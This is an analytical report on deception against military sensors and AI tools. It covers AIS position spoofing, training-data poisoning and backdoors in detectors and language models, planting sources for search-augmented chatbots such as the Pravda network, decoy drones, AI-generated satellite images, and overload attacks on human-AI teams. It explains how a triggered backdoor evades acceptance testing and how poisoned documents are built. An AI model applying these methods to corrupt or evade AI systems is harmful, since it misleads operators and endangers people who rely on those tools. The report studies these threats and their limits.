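On the night of 18 June 2021, the tracking site MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen approaching Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* puts their reported positions within two nautical miles of the base. Euronews (2021) reported that live webcams showed both ships in harbour at Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. Eleven days later, the same thing happened to the American destroyer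 USS Ross.

Goward (2021), in *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship*, points out that no other vessels seem to have been affected. Jamming or faking satellite navigation across the area would have shifted the reported positions of many ships, so somebody probably created false AIS messages for these ships alone. Nobody has proved who did it. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* suspects Russia and suggests the motive was either mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent. Defender sailed from Odesa on 23 June and had a real confrontation with Russian forces off Crimea.

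Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* began with a Swedish newspaper story about false tracks of Swedish naval vessels. The false messages looked identical to real ones at first, but analysts found a pattern in the less visible parts of the messages and searched a global database for it. Global Fishing Watch reports that they found false tracks for nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels.

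To check the naval tracks, an analyst would have needed a webcam, a satellite image or a call to the port. Someone following two warships in a crisis might well do this, but someone watching thousands of vessels usually would not, especially if a track is smooth and plausible.

### Recent spoofing of satellite navigation

A transmitter that imitates satellite-navigation signals deceives a ship's receiver, and AIS then broadcasts the false position. The crew's electronic chart shows the same false position, which conflicts with what they can see or detect by radar. The reported positions of many ships off Gaza jumped to an airport in Jordan, which any sailor would recognise as false. An error of a few kilometres in open water is harder to notice.

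In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched the AIS tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They looked for impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots, that affected several ships in the same area. They found 31 areas where such movements persisted, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. In one area, near Port Sudan in the Red Sea, ships falsely appeared to move along a straight line. Before the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025, its AIS data showed a false track at the same latitude as that line, to the fifth decimal place.

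The interference has continued in 2026, and the war with Iran brought it to much of the Persian Gulf. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships that reported trouble one night in January as they approached Long Beach.

Some crews falsify the positions their ships broadcast over AIS. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably did so, depending on how strictly they counted. The tanker Hyperion broadcast false inland positions near Vladivostok while visiting the port. People there could see the ship, so the false data could mislead only distant observers and their software. Switching AIS off would also have hidden the ship from them, but insurers and ports treat silence as suspicious.

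Falsified positions can also contradict each other. A Russian tanker transmitted positions about 800 kilometres apart on 27 August 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Software can catch such a contradiction without outside evidence if it keeps both reports instead of discarding one as an error.

Software that looks for regional spoofing can miss a false track made for one ship. Raymaker and colleagues excluded single-vessel anomalies from their trouble spots, because a faulty transmitter or the crew might have caused them. Their method also ignores displacements under five kilometres. The false approach to Sevastopol might not even have registered as an anomaly, since each ship appeared to make an ordinary voyage.

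## Corrupted training data and planted sources

Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, perhaps months before an operator first opens the software, whereas hidden instructions and false ship positions reach a tool while people are using it. A deceiver can also plant false documents in the sources a model searches, without altering the model. Researchers have made both methods work in experiments, and Russian propagandists appear to be planting documents for commercial chatbots to find. No public case shows either method corrupting a military targeting tool.

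### What the attacker changes

Many people handle training data before a model learns from it. For a vehicle detector, a satellite company may supply the images, contractors draw boxes around the vehicles and label them, and engineers may add public image collections or start from a model someone else trained. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. A report by INSS, an Israeli security think tank, points out that an attacker may only have to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it, without breaking into anything.

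The crudest way to corrupt training data is to change the labels. If someone relabels pictures of launchers as lorries, the model learns to confuse the two. The tampering tends to show early, because a reviewer who opens one of the pictures can see the mistake, and the model does worse on any correctly labelled test that includes launchers.

An attacker can also keep every label correct and alter the pictures. Suppose the attacker changes some photographs of lorries, too slightly for people to notice, so that the model represents them in nearly the same way as photographs of one type of launcher. As the model learns to call these pictures lorries, it also becomes more likely to call that launcher a lorry. The fault may affect only that type of launcher. Checking the labels doesn't catch this, because the altered pictures do show lorries.

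A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger the attacker chose. An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting wrong labels or altered pictures in the training data. INSS warns that one could lie dormant until a crisis, which leaves defenders unsure whether a model has been compromised.

### A detector that passes its acceptance test

Suppose a contractor supplies 20,000 pictures of vehicles to train a detector. Someone working there adds 200 more, in which each vehicle has a white bar painted across its roof, and draws no box around these vehicles, so the training procedure treats them as background. The detector learns that a vehicle's shape counts in favour of a flag and that a white bar counts heavily against one. In a much simplified form, it might calculate:

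score = 4v − 7b − 2

Here v is 1 if the image contains a vehicle's shape, and b is 1 if it contains a white bar; each is 0 otherwise. The detector flags the image when the score is above zero.

| Scene | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | −2 | No |
| Ordinary vehicle | +2 | Yes |
| Vehicle with a white bar | −5 | No |

The buyer tests the detector on 5,000 vehicles that it photographed itself. None has a white bar, so b is always 0, the −7 never affects a score, and the detector does as well as a clean one. Even if one vehicle in 10,000 had a white bar, the chance of the test including at least one would be only 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. If the detector normally misses 8 per cent of vehicles, the testers would then see one more miss on top of the usual 400 or so.

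The enemy later paints white bars on its launchers. An operator would still recognise the launchers, but the tool doesn't flag them. This mismatch is unusual because the operator has good grounds for trusting the tool. The test results were accurate, and the detector does find 92 per cent of ordinary vehicles. Each correct flag strengthens the operator's confidence but gives no evidence about vehicles with white bars.

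A marking that triggers a backdoor can be larger and plainer than RAND's printed patches, because the attacker trains the model to respond to it. The sensor still has to pick up the marking, and the marking has to be rare enough that testers don't come across it by accident.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that poisoning a large language model required control of a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A 0.1 per cent share of that data would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

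The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach a model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during training by checking how unpredictable the model's text became.

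The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the poisoned text made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The amount of clean training text made little difference to how many poisoned documents the attack needed.

The number of poisoned examples again largely determined success when the team planted other behaviours. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. However, further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the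 poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues tested language models, so their experiment doesn't show how many poisoned pictures it would take to corrupt a vehicle detector in a targeting tool. Training a language model to omit a brigade from a summary might also take more examples than training it to produce gibberish, because the fault is subtler. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

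The finding may also matter less for detectors than the small percentages suggest. In a collection of 20,000 vehicle pictures, 250 corrupted pictures would be more than 1 per cent. Military image collections are often small and closed, so the attacker's main difficulty is getting any picture into them.

### Documents that a tool looks up

Many AI assistants search the web or a document library before they answer, and pass what they find to the language model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, note that a planted document can manipulate both the search and the answer. The attacker needs both to go wrong:

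P(false answer) = P(document retrieved) × P(model repeats it | document retrieved)

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* gives a rough idea of how often a search finds planted pages and how often the model then repeats them. In controlled tests, about 80 per cent of queries returned the answer the attacker wanted. When the company surrounded the planted pages with more than 100,000 clean documents, the figure fell to nearly 25 per cent. If the model still gave the attacker's answer 80 per cent of the time when the search found planted pages, the search must have found them for about 30 per cent of queries. Salesforce sells AI agents and protection for them, so an independent test would be useful.

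Planting a false source on the open web can take very little work. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an entirely false web page ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated its claims, though Claude did not. The false page was the only one on the subject.

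Planted sources can also reach military staffs. War on the Rocks describes planners who increasingly rely on social media and online news to understand civilian populations and follow an adversary's messages. An AI assistant that searches these sources for them can pick up a planted page even if no one has tampered with the model.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots in this way is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year, yet some of its pages have only around 1,000 visitors a month, according to DW. Analysts suspected that the articles were meant for software because there were so many of them and so few readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, had told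 a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33 per cent of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2 per cent of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

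Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure, with only 5 per cent of answers supporting a false claim. Working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots and repeated each one, which gave 416 answers. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8 per cent of answers, nearly all from Microsoft's Copilot, and four answers used such a link to support a falsehood.

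They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as false. The Decoder's breakdown does list debunked answers separately, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard classified the answers without its coding scheme.

Sadeghi and Blachez attribute the false answers to deliberate infiltration, while Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search finds only poor ones. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow prompts about details that the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, its links would have appeared in answers to general questions too.

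For a military deceiver, the two explanations are compatible. A deceiver can mislead an intelligence officer with one false detail about a village or a depot, without changing what a chatbot writes about the war in general. Reliable sources often have nothing on such details. Alyukov and colleagues reasonably conclude that ordinary users will seldom meet these falsehoods because few of them ask such specific questions, but intelligence analysts ask them routinely.

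### Measurements from 2026

The 2026 tests fit this reading. In July, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Most of the stories concerned prominent current events, such as the shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either.

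The British think tank Demos tested how AI models handled claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, writes in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that 16.6 per cent of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aim, and another 30.9 per cent discussed its claims without warning that the source was illegitimate. A web of sites repeated the same claims, making one source look like many, so the answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links.

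flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but denies that Demos showed deliberate rigging. The objection has some merit. Miller points out that 98 per cent of the operation's audited pages gave AI crawlers unlimited access to their text, but websites generally allow this unless their owners block it. Leaked documents obtained by Bloomberg are better evidence of intent. According to International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot*, they describe a Kremlin-linked unit that created 200,000 German web pages to manipulate the sources AI uses.

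The highest rates come from a test that looked only at data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation-tracking group GDI, examined 128 answers from each of two models on contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press hardly covers.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
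| Of these, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of these, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Claude therefore stated the claim as fact in about 20 per cent of its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent.

GDI asked Mistral and Claude whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine, a question that could also come up in an operations room. GDI says Russia had not. It asked Mistral eight times, and the answers ranged from no evidence of a capture to a flat statement that it had happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. An officer could use Claude's answer safely, but a tool that condensed it to one line on a map might drop the caveat.

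Blocking known propaganda sites was of limited help. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34 in the two conditions), possibly because other sites carried the same claims. The sample is too small to settle whether blocking affects agreement.

The models may resist propaganda better when they rely only on what they learned in training. In June 2026, *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* described a benchmark, developed with the Estonian group Propastop, that allowed no web search. Claude models took six of the top ten places. The results are not directly comparable with GDI's because the questions differed, but together they suggest that a model can answer well from memory and still repeat false claims from a page it has just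 read.

Training data can carry a government's influence too. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls so much of the Chinese-language press. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Some developers now filter their training data to limit such influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its training data.

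An operator who checks an answer by opening its links may find several sites that agree because they copied one another. INSS argues more broadly that human analysts and AI systems now draw on many of the same public sources, so one corrupted source can mislead both.

### Data as a military target

Some American writers see corrupting data as a strategic opportunity. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that as armed forces come to depend on AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy in its own right, one that could profoundly affect civilians who use data too. They note that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision-support systems, as the United States has done, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

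In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti recommends that the United States corrupt rivals' training data in peacetime, as covert action under American law, so that their drones and targeting systems later misidentify American equipment. Conti calls the method cheap and scalable, and expects the victim to spend far more finding and repairing the damage. An enemy who kept using a corrupted system would make more mistakes, and one who stopped trusting it might go back to slower human methods.

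These last two benefits conflict, because a backdoor is useful only while the enemy trusts the tool. The enemy loses that trust only after discovering that something is wrong, and its engineers will then look for the fault and may remove it. A planner has to decide whether to keep a backdoor secret for one important day or let the enemy find it and start doubting all its systems.

Conti says only that poisoning may make errors statistically more likely, and he rejects the claim that it would "ensure misidentification". He also warns that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States.

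### Access and feedback

The case for poisoning is strongest where the target relies on the public web. An Iranian officer who asks a commercial chatbot about an American base is exposed to planted pages, which can be put online without spies. But everyone else who asks about that base will get the same false information, including journalists, aid workers and the planter's own analysts. The Pravda network's operators may not mind misleading all these people, but a government that wanted to fool one enemy headquarters would have to consider the effect on everyone else.

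A closed military detector is much harder to reach. Conti concedes that compromising an enemy engineer would be the surest route but also the most difficult and dangerous, which weakens his claim that the method is cheap. An attacker might instead corrupt a public image collection or a freely available model and hope that the enemy builds on it. Conti considers the American armed forces particularly exposed to this because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

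Defenders cannot count on catching poisoned training data. INSS judges that poisoned samples that look valid are hard for screening tools to detect, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small changes. Researchers are developing better ways to search models for backdoors.

The attacker's larger problem is not knowing whether the poisoning worked. The samples have to enter the right collection, survive cleaning, teach the model the intended fault and outlast later retraining, and the sensor then has to detect the marking. If each step had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only 17 per cent of the time, and the attacker can't observe any of them. By contrast, someone planting pages for a commercial chatbot can check the result by asking it a question the next day, though GDI's eight different replies from Mistral show that even this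 takes repeated tries.

A planner could test a backdoor by driving marked vehicles where the enemy is looking. Suppose the enemy normally reacts to three vehicles in ten. A single marked vehicle that draws no reaction is weak evidence, since seven in ten ordinary vehicles draw none either. The planner would need nine marked vehicles in a row to draw no reaction before chance became an unlikely explanation, because nine ordinary vehicles would all go without a reaction only about 4 per cent of the time (0.7⁹).

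Every such trip also adds images of the marking to the enemy's archive. The backdoor may survive if the enemy labels only the images its detector has flagged. But if it also labels even a modest random sample of the unflagged images, marked vehicles may be included and labeled correctly, and retraining on those images could weaken the backdoor before the planner has used it.

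## Decoys, synthetic images and overload

A decoy gives the deceiver quicker feedback than a poisoned model, because an enemy who is fooled by it may shoot at it. It can fool a sensor and its software, the person who interprets their output, or both. American doctrine, as quoted by Finabel (2025), a centre for cooperation among European armies, allows for either effect, but reports from war seldom establish whether a decoy fooled the equipment or the person.

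### How a decoy pays off

An enemy who believes in a decoy may waste a weapon or misjudge where the real forces are. Even a decoy the enemy rejects uses up attention or computing capacity, as in the earlier launcher example. Maurin expects an imitation to work best while it is new, because a system trained on confirmed examples of a fake will label it as one. Maurin has not tested this on automated tools.

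Maurin's first test of profit, whether the enemy spends more on the decoy than the deceiver does, comes down to a ratio:

R = n × c / d

Here n is the average number of interceptors the enemy uses on each decoy, c is the price of an interceptor and d is the price of the decoy. If R is above 1, the deceiver spends less than the enemy. Maurin estimates that a Russian decoy drone costs less than $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. One $500,000 missile fired at a $10,000 decoy gives an R of 50. But one of Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drones gives an R of 0.25, so Ukraine would have to use more than four Stings per decoy to spend more than Russia. A decoy that costs much less than $10,000 would raise R in Russia's favor.

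The second test is whether the decoy gives the deceiver freedom of action. A decoy can pass this test even when it costs more than the interceptor. Ukraine also launches decoy drones, and Ukrainian sources quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* said the decoys draw Russian fire and armed drones can fly past while the Russians reload.

### Matching camera, heat and radar

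A decoy has to resemble the real object in whatever the enemy's sensors record. An inflatable tank may look right in a photograph, but a thermal camera will show no warm engine, and plastic sheeting reflects much less radar energy than steel. The maker has to add a heat source and a radar reflector.

Russia has imported about 110 million euros' worth of dummy aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and other weapons, mostly from China, according to *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026). The trade-data platform Import Genius inferred from the customs code that the goods were plastic sheeting. Brüggmann writes that the full-size models can copy the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar, but this claim does not show how often they have done so.

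How closely a decoy must resemble a real target depends on how the enemy combines its sensors. Suppose a decoy passes a camera check 90 per cent of the time, a heat check 80 per cent and a radar check 70 per cent, and that the checks are independent. If the enemy's fusion system accepts only objects that pass all three, the decoy is accepted about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). If two out of three are enough, it is accepted about 90 per cent of the time. But the stricter rule makes it easier to hide a real launcher, because the deceiver has to defeat only one sensor.

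### Gerbera and Parodiya drones

Russia's best-known decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, fly among the armed drones they imitate. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso, both have the same triangular wing and flight pattern as the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. Both also carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector, which sends them back towards the radar. The lens makes a small drone look about as large on radar as an armed one.

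Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that the Parodiya has no warhead and is smaller and cheaper than a Geran. Ukraine has recorded it since at least autumn 2024.

Russia planned the decoy drones in late 2022 under the code name Operation False Target, according to an anonymous source in the Associated Press's *Operation False Target*. By November 2024, a factory at Alabuga in Tatarstan was making about 40 unarmed drones a day and about ten armed ones, which cost an estimated $50,000 each.

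These figures give a rough idea of when decoys are worth the money. At $10,000 each, 40 decoys cost as much as eight armed drones. Suppose Russia launches a day's output of ten armed drones and 40 decoys at once, and the defenders can shoot down 30 but can't tell which are armed. On average, four armed drones will get through. If Russia had bought eight more armed drones instead of the decoys, the defenders would have shot down all 18. Against a weak defence that can stop only five drones, an average of nine armed drones would get through with the decoys, compared with 13 if Russia had bought the extra armed drones. If the defenders can shoot down all 50, no armed drones get through and the decoys only use up ammunition.

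Two of the Associated Press's sources said that decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine in November 2024. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, put the share at half on one occasion (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and at 40 per cent on another (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*).

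Hit rates allow a separate estimate of the share of decoys. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that hits equalled 17.27 per cent of all launches that December and 28.21 per cent of strike-drone launches. If both percentages count the same hits, strike drones made up 61 per cent of all launches (17.27 / 28.21) and decoys the other 39 per cent.

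The Institute's figures do not show how much the decoys helped. Hits rose from 2 or 3 per cent of launches in early 2025 to between 11.5 and 18.7 per cent from April, while the share of decoys seems to have fallen. The hit rate might have been lower without decoys, but Russia also changed its other tactics.

The older decoy shares may no longer hold, because Russia has moved towards jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Vivdych (2026) reported in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* that 52 of the 77 drones on the night before 2 December were jet-powered. If none of the jets was a decoy, decoys made up at most 32 per cent of that attack. Russia was still sending Gerberas alongside the jets in September, according to Ukrinform's *Ігнат* (2026). But radar also measures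 speed, so a slow foam drone that passes for an ordinary Shahed probably can't pass for a jet.

### What the drones fooled

There is strong evidence that the decoys fool radar. Ihnat told the Associated Press that each drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude, and that the Air Force cannot identify it in flight.

Ukrainian crews know that many of the drones are decoys, but they can't tell which ones. This is ambiguity-increasing, or A-type, deception, and Associated Press' anonymous source described the aim as a feeling of "complete uncertainty". Ihnat said that people can recognise a decoy later by sound or sight, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Air Force warns of threat from decoy drones*. But a Ukrainian sharpshooter told Associated Press that his unit finds out only after shooting a drone down. The two may have meant different drones. The sharpshooter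 had seen one stuffed with rags and foam, and if it had an ordinary Shahed body, nobody could have recognised it as a decoy from outside.

A crew that correctly identifies a decoy may still have good reason to use an interceptor on it. Ihnat said that Gerberas and similar drones have long carried cameras and sometimes several kilograms of explosive, according to Censor.NET's *Decoy drones also pose a danger*. A camera with a live feed can show Russia where the air defences are.

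None of these accounts shows that a decoy drone fooled an AI classifier. An analyst quoted by CEPA, an American think tank, suggested that AI could eventually help defenders tell decoys from real drones by comparing size, motor sound and flight pattern. *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025), from the Institute for Science and International Security, notes that decoys also make it harder to count after an attack how many real Shaheds Russia launched, so a model trained on records of those launches could learn from wrong labels.

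### Dummy soldiers and a visible launcher

In November 2026 Russian forces began placing mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied Ukraine to imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) relies on footage from the Telegram channel Exilenova+, whose analysts said the mannequins were "likely" meant to counter AI drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

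The guess is reasonable, because a detector that judges single frames cannot notice that a soldier never moves, while a person who watches for a minute might. But the mannequins could equally be meant to fool a human drone pilot who has only seconds to decide, or to reassure a driver. Militarnyi does not report that they fooled any drone, with or without AI.

Another Russian dummy seems to have been meant to fool people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes fake weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near real equipment, which they hide much better. An operator who finds the dummy may stop searching before finding the real equipment. The trick depends on this human habit, since a detector would keep searching after its first find.

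Public reports of dummies come mostly from people who recognised them. If a dummy works, the attacker may announce that it destroyed a real launcher and never learn otherwise. Counting published cases therefore doesn't show how often dummies fool people or AI tools.

### The painted aircraft in Iran

A false story about decoys spread widely in the first days of the war with Iran. On 5 March 2026 a Telegram user posted what looked like a satellite picture of an airfield. It showed two aircraft silhouettes and a bomb crater where a third should have been, as if the third aircraft had only been painted on the ground. The next day a Facebook post claimed that Iran had painted such decoys at more than a hundred airbases. That post drew over 224,000 reactions, according to Islam in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*.

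The picture was made with AI. Islam found SynthID in it, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add to their output. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, collects findings from several other fact-checkers. AFP noticed that the silhouettes were identical and too large for the nearby buildings, and that the crater was unusually symmetrical. Another detection tool gave a 99.8 per cent probability that the picture was AI-generated. The watermark is the strongest of this evidence because the generator itself adds it, and finding it does not depend on judging how the picture looks. A missing watermark would not show that a picture is real, since the picture could come from a generator that adds none.

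The finding removes the evidence for this strike, but it doesn't prove that Iran had no painted aircraft. Iran used decoys in its war with Iraq in the 1980s. In a related case that is still unresolved, the Israeli military published video on 4 March of a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter, and some viewers suspected a decoy. Manojlović found no official confirmation. The strike video alone apparently could not settle the matter, though wreckage or a close photograph might.

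An intelligence officer who accepted the airfield picture would have misjudged American targeting and how well paint works against it. A planner on another side might have copied an unproven trick.

### Satellite images that no satellite took

The airfield picture misled the public through social media. A more ambitious deceiver might try to slip such pictures into the images an intelligence agency buys. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, describes a scenario in which an attacker breaks into the supply chain of a commercial satellite company and adds AI-generated images to those an opponent collects. The opponent's analysts underestimate the forces in one area, its commanders send troops there, and the troops suffer heavy losses. Afterwards the opponent wastes time on internal investigations.

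Meier calls the scenario hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated parts of it.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Generate satellite images that follow a real map | Researchers did this for Scotland, using OpenStreetMap data |
| Generate images of anywhere on Earth and add buildings or roads | A published method, Text2Earth, can do this |
| Put the images into an opponent's supply unnoticed | Scenario only |
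| Make commanders act on them | Scenario only |

People are generally poor at spotting generated pictures. Meier cites one study in which participants misjudged 38.7 per cent of the photographs, and another in which 1,276 people got about half wrong, no better than guessing. These studies used ordinary pictures such as faces, and the participants were not imagery analysts.

An operator and a detector would probably agree about a fake satellite image, because both would be reading the same false scene. The defender's best check is another source. If a second company's satellite passes over an hour later, the forger has to falsify that image and each later one, with the right shadows and weather every time. The attack may therefore be more useful for a few hours before an assault than for hiding a division all summer.

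Meier also considers using large numbers of fake pictures to overload an opponent who searches social media for intelligence. If a leaked photograph reveals an air-defence launcher's location, the launcher's owner could post thousands of fake pictures showing similar launchers elsewhere. Image generators that start from the outlines of a real vehicle make fewer obvious mistakes, such as the wrong number of axles. Meier judged in March 2025 that making realistic pictures in such numbers was still very difficult, because a person had to check their quality. Generators may well have improved since, though the airfield picture had visible flaws a year later.

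The volume of footage can matter even without AI. As the Islamic State group advanced on Mosul in 2014, it used a single hashtag to fill social media with footage of armed convoys. Meier thinks this made the force look larger and probably helped to paralyse Iraqi decision-making, though the defeat also had other causes.

### Phones with invented owners

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies to propose a device that imitates the mobile phones of fictitious people. Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026) describes the request, which was open from 23 September to 21 October.

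The device is a defence against enemies who study phone metadata, such as locations and device numbers, without listening to calls. Software can learn a base's daily routine from this data and flag any change. A sudden cluster of phones might indicate an important visitor, and a sudden silence might mean a unit is preparing for a mission. A researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *US Military Smartphones Targeted Through Roaming and Ad Tech* (2026) linked some attempts to track American personnel during the war with Iran to an Iranian phone operator.

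The Pentagon wants each device to run at least two AI "personas", and eventually four or more, that produce signals resembling a real person's daily life. The device should weigh less than two pounds and run for up to 36 hours. The Pentagon would accept one that defeats basic traffic analysis, but ultimately wants one that defeats behavioural tracking by advanced AI. If soldiers left a base while their decoy phones kept up the usual routine, the enemy's software would detect no change in the signals.

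Japan used a similar idea in 1941, when it sent decoy radio signals to convince American analysts that its fleet was at home while the fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor. The new request is unusual because it names automated analysis as the target. Nobody has shown that the device would work, since it must still go through design and prototype phases before delivery. Decoy phones would also do little to protect a soldier whose real phone the enemy has already identified, and the Citizen Lab researcher described the wartime tracking as "very specific user targeting".

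### Dual denial of decision

Decoy drones use up interceptors and crews' attention. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related attack on teams of people and AI, called "dual denial of decision", that would exhaust the computer and the person together.

On the computing side, the attack builds on sponge attacks, which feed a model inputs designed to take as much time and energy as possible to process. Language models are more exposed than many image classifiers because they may work far longer on one text than on another, while those classifiers do about the same amount of calculation for every picture.

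As a safeguard, many teams let the software handle cases in which it has high confidence and send the uncertain ones to a person. An attacker can exploit this by designing inputs that the model can't classify confidently, so that it keeps sending cases to the operator. The attack can work without fooling the operator, who may judge every case correctly and still run out of time.

A standard formula for queues shows how quickly this could happen. If items arrive at random and review times vary randomly, the average time from an item's arrival to the operator's decision is:

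T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of items the operator can review in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. Suppose the operator can review 60 an hour and 45 normally arrive.

| Extra items per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 12 minutes |
| 14 | 1 hour |
| 20 | Keeps growing |

In an invented example, 14 extra items an hour increase the operator's workload by less than a third but make each decision take 15 times as long. With 20 extra items an hour, the backlog grows by five items an hour for as long as the attack lasts. A real unit would probably bring in a second operator or deal with the most urgent items first.

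Researchers have tested sponge attacks on models, but Tag and colleagues gave only non-military example scenarios for the combined attack and left the vulnerability of real teams to future research. No public experiment appears to have tried the combined attack on a working team. Such a test would have to measure how many correct decisions the team makes in time, because the model's accuracy and the operator's accuracy could both look normal while the backlog grew.

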